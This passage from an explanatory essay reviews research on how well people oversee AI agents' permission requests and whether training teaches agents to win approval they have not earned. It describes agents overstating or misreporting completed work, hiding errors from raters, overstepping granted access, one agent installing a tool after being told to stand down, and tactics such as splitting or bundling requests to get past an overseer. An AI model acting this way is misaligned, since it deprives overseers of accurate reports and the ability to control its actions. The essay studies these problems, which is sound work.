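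A manager who knows how many options exist can do better. In an example from the same paper, an overseer who is fairly sure that there are three projects refuses to choose any unless the applicant proposes all three. Similarly, if the monthly bill lists five large items, the storage manager can insist on a proposal for each before approving any.

### Which side effects the agent asks about

Agents that ask permission for side effects have to choose which ones to ask about. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that changes only those features of its environment that its user has explicitly permitted it to change. It can ask about other features, and it chooses its questions to minimize its largest possible regret.

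Suppose the storage agent isn't allowed to delete the old backups, which would save $3,000 a month, or to slow down access to archived files, which would save $800 a month. It doesn't know whether the manager would mind either change. If the manager would accept both, the agent is missing $3,800 in monthly savings. The agent asks about the backups because either answer reduces that possible loss to $800, while asking about the archive would still leave a possible loss of $3,000.

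This method produces few questions and concentrates them on a few subjects. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested a related method for learning what a person values. The system asked nothing about most combinations of situation and action, and up to eight questions about each of a few that had a large effect. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of how language-model agents question people before planning, likewise gives a question no value if, given what the agent already knows, the same plan is best whatever the answer. For example, it is pointless to ask about slower access to the archive if the manager has already agreed to close all of it.

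A short list of important questions suits a busy manager, but here the agent measures importance by savings, so it asks only about the restrictions that keep it from lowering the bill. The closed office's accounts add nothing to the savings, so the agent has no reason to ask about them separately. Leaving an effect out is safe if the agent treats everything it hasn't asked about as forbidden, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh's agent does. An agent that treats those effects as permitted can avoid a refusal by not asking.

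Another measure of a question's worth is information gain, or how much the answer changes the agent's beliefs about what the person wants. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes this measure for agents that learn a penalty for side effects from people's responses. An agent using it might ask about a folder of old photographs because it was unsure, even if the answer wouldn't affect the bill. The manager would face more questions, but potential savings would have less influence on which questions the agent asked.

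### Splitting a large change into small requests

An applicant can also choose how much to put into each request. Suppose the manager approves any deletion with less than a 5% chance of destroying something the company needs. The agent makes 20 requests, each with an independent 2% chance, and the manager approves them all. The chance that at least one destroys something important is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The manager would have refused if the agent had put all 20 deletions in one request.

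Small requests can also depend on each other. If the closed office's accounts exist in the archive and in the backups, deleting the archive copy is safe because the backups remain. A month later, deleting the backups looks just as safe to a manager who remembers that the archive held the same files. Each request could accurately describe the data as it was when someone first checked it, and approving both would still destroy the accounts.

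Splitting a plan into separate requests can also worsen the default, which is what happens if the overseer refuses. Suppose moving a database to a cheaper provider would leave the company 2 points worse off, so the manager would refuse the whole plan. The agent first asks to move half of it, and the manager approves because a trial seems harmless. With the data in two places, stopping would leave the company 5 points worse off than at the start, so the manager now prefers to finish the move and lose 2. Each approval was reasonable at the time, but together they produced a result the manager would have rejected.

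Environmental regulators call this problem project splitting. A developer can avoid an environmental assessment by dividing a large project into parts that are each too small to need one. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting peat extraction and other projects below fixed sizes. The court objected that a whole class of projects could escape assessment even though their combined effect on the environment was significant.

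A developer usually has to decide to split a project, but an agent that works step by step makes small requests by default. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, the user sees many commands one at a time. Even if the agent isn't trying to conceal what the commands add up to, the user still has to work it out.

The opposite tactic is to combine requests. If fifty clean-up steps are worth 6 to the manager and deleting the backups is worth −4, a single request for everything is worth 2, and a manager who can't separate the parts should approve it. Ali and colleagues likewise find that a proposer facing a majority vote can benefit from attaching side benefits or even settled issues to a proposal. The agent therefore gains from being able to make requests larger or smaller, and a rule that simply required one or the other wouldn't remove that advantage.

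### When the agent drafts the rules

Some coding tools draft the allow rules that their users adopt. *Annoyed by Claude Code permission prompts?*, a user's guide, describes a Claude Code command that searches past sessions for clearly safe commands that have repeatedly triggered permission prompts. It then recommends a ranked list of them for the user to paste into a settings file. The guide suggests repeating this every few weeks. Its examples are low-risk, such as listing the files in a folder or showing the state of a project.

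The user has the final say and also gains from fewer interruptions. But the tool has chosen which rules the user considers, and a user who pastes in the whole list decides all at once on permissions that would otherwise have come up separately. The procedure resembles the merger authority's. A safety test determines which rules can appear, and the tool favors those that would have prevented the most prompts. Armstrong and Vickers's threshold rule would apply a stricter safety test to the rules that give the agent the most freedom.

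A rule's wording matters as much as which commands it covers. An agent may have used a storage program a hundred times to list files. A rule that allows only listing would stop the approval prompts, and so would one that allows the whole program, but the broader rule might also let the agent delete the files. If the agent drafts only the broader rule, users have to think of the narrower one on their own.

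## How well do people judge the requests AI agents put to them?

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they get while the agent works but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published these figures in August, when it was about to make auto mode the default for many users.

Many users also write rules so that fewer prompts appear. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is almost as permissive because Python can run nearly any code. Anthropic doesn't say whether these percentages are of all active users or only those with rules. If they cover all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. 62% of users had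 at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

An approval rate of 97% could come from careful or careless reviewing, so it is informative only alongside some measure of which requests people refuse. If 98 of every 100 commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. Someone who refused three of every 100 commands at random would approve 97%, but would catch on average only 3% of the unsafe ones.

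Users reject plans more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but the two rates are not directly comparable. A user may reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design. Users also see plans before work starts, when changing course is easy, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work already under way.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because it may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep the work moving. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

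Users can fail to stop a harmful action because they never looked at it, or because they looked and couldn't tell what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found both problems in a collection of 290 reports about agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

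### One dangerous command among routine ones

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured.

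Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, testers refused six and approved 110.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue or habit, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures.

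The study has several limits. Its result supported a change Anthropic was making to its own default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and may have assumed the test environment was safe. Anthropic gives no figures for safe commands in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among routine ones, but developers protecting their own data might refuse more often.

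In real use, harmful actions do get past people. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and whose severity was at least production-level, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate in ordinary sessions is presumably much lower, since the sessions examined had already been flagged.

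In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who saw fewer prompts didn't judge them better, which suggests that fatigue isn't the main problem. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

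One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten that a model referred to them, including all seven that went too far. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

| How the group gave permission | Average number of prompts | Approval rate when asked about actions beyond the task |
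|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Decided on actions referred by a model | 10.0 | 46% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions reached participants as prompts. The comparison of approval rates is exploratory, and it partly reflects who saw each prompt. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, and they may have been the most likely to refuse. This difference in who saw the prompts can't explain the overall result, because that result includes the actions their rules blocked. After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that decided on everything, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points.

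Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. But people in the group with rules were prompted 56 times about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of those prompts. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so feeling in control did not indicate how much they had stopped.

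### What the approval screen shows

Even a careful person can't act on a fact the request leaves out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. The storage manager wouldn't learn about the closed office's accounts from a prompt like that.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the content and layout of a request matter. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

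Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The first screen briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the action's consequence. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's rule.

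| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the 55% figure, because each participant made only 12 decisions. The first two screens didn't show the user's instructions or the earlier steps, so people using them could not have recognized some violations however carefully they read.

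The benefit of reorganizing the facts is less certain. Unsafe approvals fell by another 8.3 points between the third and fourth screens, or 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The fourth screen also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen.

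Better screens also led people to refuse more safe requests. This would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer than in the experiment. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and people judge them at the same rates as these volunteers. With the short description, they would approve 55 unsafe requests and refuse about 825 safe ones. With the consequence screen, they would approve about 24 unsafe requests and refuse about 1,400 safe ones. Stopping 31 more unsafe requests would mean refusing nearly 600 more safe ones. That may be worthwhile for permanent deletions but not for edits that anyone can undo. People might also become less careful if they rarely saw an unsafe request.

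The last two screens contain the same facts, so comparing them is close to an experiment on framing. But the researchers arranged the facts to help people judge the request, using a record that didn't rely on the agent's own account. They didn't test whether an agent could win approval by how it arranged true facts. If layout affects decisions, it could increase unsafe approvals as well as reduce them.

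The way a warning is presented also seems to affect whether people notice problems. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with AI assistants that the researchers had secretly tampered with. Only 8.6% noticed anything questionable when a notice at the start warned them about risks, compared with 20% when a reminder accompanied every answer and 25% when an alert interrupted the work. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but reports the rates for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

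### Plausible plans and convincing explanations

People can find it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one, even though a plan gives them much more to read than a single command. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. The assistant carried out six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight and paying off a credit card. Three of its initial plans were sound and three had faults. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

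Just over half of the participants couldn't edit the plans. Averaging the published figures for this group shows that about 87% trusted the sound plans and about 87% trusted the faulty ones. The researchers could therefore learn almost nothing about a plan's quality from whether these participants trusted it.

Some of the plans' faults were minor. The assistant completed the credit card task correctly about three-quarters of the time despite an imperfect plan. The plan for exchanging currency was much worse because it put two transactions into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained this limit, but about 84% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

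The other participants could edit the plans. Their edits raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but lowered it from about 92% to about 78% on an alarm-setting task, where the original plan was already correct and some of the changes made it worse. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty plans because they were clearly organized and covered most of what the task required. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they are willing to push back but not that they reject the right ones.

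People can make the same mistake when they review finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check answers from a web-browsing agent. The study compared three kinds of summary, each used with two wrong answers and one right one. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and the agent's assumptions.

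The comparison between summaries is weak because each one came with different tasks, so some errors may have been easier to find. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable or that they could see supporting evidence. But sensible steps can rest on a bad assumption, and the evidence shown can be genuine but incomplete. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a later interface from the same researchers improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

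Explanations can have a similar effect. In a fact-checking experiment cited by He and colleagues, convincing explanations from a language model led people to rely on it too much when it was wrong. Drawing on other experiments, Hossain and colleagues say explanations can increase this overreliance unless they make the answer easier to check. If the storage agent explained that it had compared every old backup with a newer one, the manager might approve the deletion without realizing that the agent had compared only the file names. Showing the manager two files with the same name but different contents would reveal the problem.

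People often remain confident after missing an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They readily identified faults when the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

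Time spent on the task was a better sign of success than confidence was. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect. But successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. A count of clicks or messages could therefore miss the most useful part of a review.

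A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. An agent that is usually right could still make its overseer less careful without trying to.

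These participants were judging completed code rather than granting permission, and they could investigate for as long as they liked. A manager who approves a deletion because a test passed makes a similar judgment, usually with less time, and may be unable to undo a mistake.

### Does supervising agents wear down the skill it needs?

The experiments above measure people over minutes or hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows over longer periods because supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of the routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

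Agents could make this worse. A person who only approves an agent's work has fewer reasons to look for evidence or consider alternatives. The agent also produces more plans, commands and messages than anyone can follow closely, so the person turns to shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

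They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, approvals from tired people count as successes too. Training could then favor confident summaries and simplified plans that people find easy to skim. People would check those requests even less carefully, and the next round of approvals would be a poorer guide to which actions were right.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for poor judgment. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills and reduced vigilance among users of automation, and developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is quite different from judging an agent's request, and a change in brain activity doesn't show that someone has become worse at spotting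 errors. The paper reports no experiment of its own and describes no study that tested how well people judged agents' requests before and after months of supervising them.

The refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell within a single session. That suggests fatigue or habit, so it doesn't show whether people lose knowledge through lack of practice. A break might restore a tired person's attention, but it wouldn't restore lost knowledge.

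The coding experiment supports only part of the argument. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in Python resolved 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Knowledge of the work therefore seems to help, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People with more experience of AI agents did no better, but the researchers found no sign that they did worse. A study of 36 people at one point in time could easily miss a gradual decline. In a separate interview, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

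Technical expertise doesn't guarantee better oversight. Among people who saw only the initial notice, Li and colleagues found that 6.8% of those with advanced technical expertise noticed tampering, compared with 9.6% of the others. They suggest that the experts focused on the quality of the assistant's answers and overlooked how it had produced them. The difference amounts to only a few people, so it is weak evidence that expertise makes oversight worse.

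Checking less can also be sensible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, who mostly gave agents fairly small tasks. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, such developers spot-check the work and rely on rules of thumb rather than review everything. That may be a good use of time when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. It becomes risky if people keep the same habits when an agent starts asking permission to do something permanent.

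Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that search engines give people results to evaluate, while people using an agent are expected to authorize actions in a plan that is already running. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough, given how quickly agents are improving. These are reasons to doubt that adaptation will solve the problem, but they don't show that it won't. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of that gain, but the result suggests that people can get better at checking an agent's work when they learn what they missed.

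The storage manager would get little feedback of this kind. After a year of approving deletions without opening a backup, the manager might forget which offices have closed and which records have no other copy.

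## Do AI systems learn to win approval they have not earned?

Developers use people's approval to train AI systems as well as to supervise them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs the second model scores highly. If raters approve some bad work, training can reward whatever made that work look good. Small experiments have produced this effect, and current agents often overstate what they have done. Researchers know much less about how training affects agents' requests for permission.

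### Raters who see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF favors when the rater can't see everything the system does. The rater might see only a log, form a belief about what happened, and rate the work by its expected value under that belief. Training then favors the system whose work looks best to the rater, even if another system's work is better.

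Their main example is about installing software, but it also fits the storage agent. Suppose the agent tries to move files to cheaper storage and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 to the company, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a failure that the agent hides is worth −6 because nobody repairs the damage. Not attempting the move is worth 0. The manager sees only the log and can't tell a hidden failure from a move the agent never attempted. If the manager believes there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure when the log shows no move, that log gets a rating of 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

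| What the agent does with errors | Average value to the company | Average rating from the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Shows them | (6 − 4)/2 = 1 | 1 |
| Hides them | (6 − 6)/2 = 0 | (6 − 0.6)/2 = 2.7 |

Training on these ratings would teach the agent to hide errors. Showing errors would earn a better rating only if the manager thought that, when the log showed none, a failure had occurred more than two-thirds of the time. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation, because the agent improves its rating by making the manager overestimate its work.

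A suspicious rater can cause a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose an agent's successful move leaves no message, and the manager rating it thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success. The manager then rates a success worth 6 points at 0.6. If the agent instead writes a long report proving that the move worked, and reading it takes up time worth 1 point, the rating is 5. Training therefore favors the report, although the company would be better off without it.

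Lang and colleagues prove that when a worse system gets higher ratings than the best one, the worse system must inflate its results, overjustify its work or do both. They assume that the same events always look the same to the rater. Their proof describes the result of perfect training, and they ran their tests on tiny simulated problems, so neither shows how far training pushes a real model. A rater who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned without error would give accurate ratings on average, even without seeing the work.

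### Two experiments from 2024

Early experiments tested this idea on language models much weaker than today's. They matter now mainly as history.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and a version of DeepSeek-Coder to write programs. They paid 45 people to judge outputs from before and after training, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

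| Task and source of the training score | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, scored by a model of how people judge such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, scored on the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct after training. The question-answering model had learned to make up more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed evaluators' quick tests. Evaluators spent at least as long on these outputs as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Models trained for correctness misled people much less often when they were wrong.

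Fluri, Chandna and Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious faults in it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The models that scored the answers had no access to the stories. Training therefore had little chance of making the answers more accurate, but it could still make them more persuasive.

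A rerun of one of the two question-answering setups used full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training score no longer improved at the expense of correctness. The rerun didn't repeat the tests on people. The shortened stories in the original setup can't fully explain the conflict between score and correctness, because the conflict also disappeared when the newer model used those same shortened stories, although accuracy then stayed close to chance.

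Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators often lack information too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about well-run training, but it fits Lang and colleagues' theory. The models that scored answers couldn't see the story, so their scores couldn't reflect correctness and rewarded persuasion instead. The resulting answers persuaded people who had the story in front of them. The storage manager, who never opens a backup, is in much the same position as the scoring models.

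Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of booking. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies stopped but the model still discouraged bookings.

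In a task resembling therapy, the researchers had only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behavior. It shows that models can learn during training to find and exploit such users, but not how common such users are. Williams and colleagues add that models usually have no information about the paid raters who judge them, so they can't tailor their answers to individuals. A workplace agent that remembers past requests could have much more information about its overseers, including which managers tend to approve without reading.

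### Flattery and trust

Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

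People who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The company had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that tests of flattery generally show when it occurs but not what causes it.

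Flattery can also make people trust a model more. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants had more confidence in the ability and integrity of a flattering model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. Given a choice of response styles, most preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. People who choose an assistant this way select for flattery even if nobody trains the model on their ratings.

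These experiments concerned personal matters and didn't test whether people who trust a flattering agent also approve more of its requests. However, a manager who trusted the storage agent's judgment would have less reason to open the backups.

### Reports that hide unfinished work

Evidence on current agents comes mostly from the reports they write about their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to check whether a payments service was ready for release. The models included Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, which their developers have since updated. Nothing prevented the agents from finishing, and each collection was small enough for every model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one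 line unique to it.

Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed that the review was complete, 27.5% didn't mention the gap and 19.6% admitted it. The share that misled the reader, either by claiming the review was complete or by not mentioning the gap, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the same model family, more capable models were no more likely to admit a gap.

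Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. But the study used only five tasks, which were made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so its rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

Overstatement is also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 37% of them, the agent's records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. One agent told a user that its change would create some missing database tables. When the user restarted the server and got the same errors, the agent discovered that its code had discarded every instruction for creating the tables.

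The researchers separately classified 339 claims from cases in which users had objected and agents had admitted a problem, and found that 69% overstated success. Users have more reason to object when an agent overstates its success than when it understates it, so this figure doesn't show that agents' mistakes are generally overstatements.

Agents sometimes overstate their results even after receiving feedback that contradicts their claims. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the model Qwen3.6 built a web research agent. It reported that this agent was complete and validated, and that all of its citations resolved. Qwen3.6 had already seen the judge's feedback from one round earlier, which said that the judge had found no matching citations in either trial case.

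An agent's report on finished work often affects how its overseer responds to its next request for permission. If the storage agent reports that it has reviewed every old backup when it has opened only a third of them, the manager may grant an exemption based on a review that the agent never completed.

### Requests for permission and access

A direct test would give an agent a task that needs only limited access and let it request any permissions from an overseer. Researchers would then check whether it requested more than the task needed, and whether it described the request differently when it stood to gain from approval. None of the experiments below does all of this, although some come close.

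Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which tools agents choose when all of them are available. An agent asked to check a calendar, for example, might have one tool that reads only the calendar and another that can also reach email and files. Each of the 544 scenarios offered three limited tools and three more powerful ones, and the researchers checked that any of the six could do the job. Six of the 11 models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 65%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

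The researchers also made the limited tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but in 13 it switched to a powerful tool after trying one limited tool, and in 35 it did so after trying two. It may sometimes have switched because it reasonably guessed that the limited tools were broken. The agents didn't have to persuade anyone, so the test shows a preference for broad access but not how an agent would argue for it.

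*DelegationBench* (2026) describes two other tests. In AuthorizationBench, agents went beyond what their users had authorized in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked first. AuthBench has coding agents write file access rules and scores whether the rules allow enough access without allowing too much. This comes close to testing for excessive requests, but it doesn't show whether an agent would make a biased case for its rules. DelegationBench itself found that, while working, models asked for permission less often than their own judgments of the same situations implied they should.

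Other experiments instruct an AI to seek approval. In one experiment, *LLM Wardens* (2026) instructs a coding assistant to use a series of yes-or-no questions to get a non-technical user to share their entire home directory for a simple website project. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) has one agent submit a proposal to another for approval. In some versions, the first agent is told to "do whatever it takes", while in the baseline it follows the normal process and accepts the decision. Instructing a model to persuade tests its ability to do so, but not its tendency. The baseline could reveal more about that tendency if researchers compared models before and after training on approvals.

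*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent shaped a decision without such instructions. A researcher asked the agent whether it had any insights from that day. The agent correctly identified a configuration problem and presented a tool from some forwarded material as the solution. The researcher replied "continué", which they normally used to mean "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began immediately, although a second agent responsible for oversight had told it to stand down. A single incident can't show whether training caused the agent to frame the tool favorably or to read an ambiguous word as consent.

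### Error, habit or learned influence?

Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes, since agents also get permissions wrong in ways that leave them with less freedom. When an agent summarizes its work to continue in a new session, it sometimes invents a restriction. In one set of tests in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), this happened in 5.0% of summaries. The rate fell to 1.8% when the researchers replaced the vague instruction "Some actions need approval" with a more specific one.

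Random error is a weaker explanation when the mistakes in reports all favor the agent. In *AgentSWE*, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine said the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure did. The numbers are small, but random mistakes should sometimes make finished work sound unfinished.

Models may also have copied their habits from people, whose progress reports are often optimistic. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. A model that learned from such examples could ask for too much access even if it was never rewarded for getting approval. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) considers a similar explanation for phone agents that decide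 which permission pop-ups to accept. It found large differences between models, so a shared human habit is unlikely to explain everything.

Another possibility is that graders reward confident, tidy reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a report admitting a gap may score lower than one claiming to be complete, though they didn't test this. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In later training, OpenAI rewarded honest admissions of failure, but the GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Yang, He and colleagues cite a model that was trained to predict the results of agents' actions and learned to add assurances of success. These raised its scores from an AI judge but didn't make its predictions more accurate.

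Undue influence doesn't require intent, so this explanation doesn't rule it out. If training on graders' tastes teaches a model to word its requests confidently, and that wording leads the manager to approve a bad deletion, the model has learned undue influence even if no request for permission ever appeared in training.

Smyth and colleagues offer another explanation, in which training never rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough, models may always have done the work they reported. Training would then not have taught them to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks.

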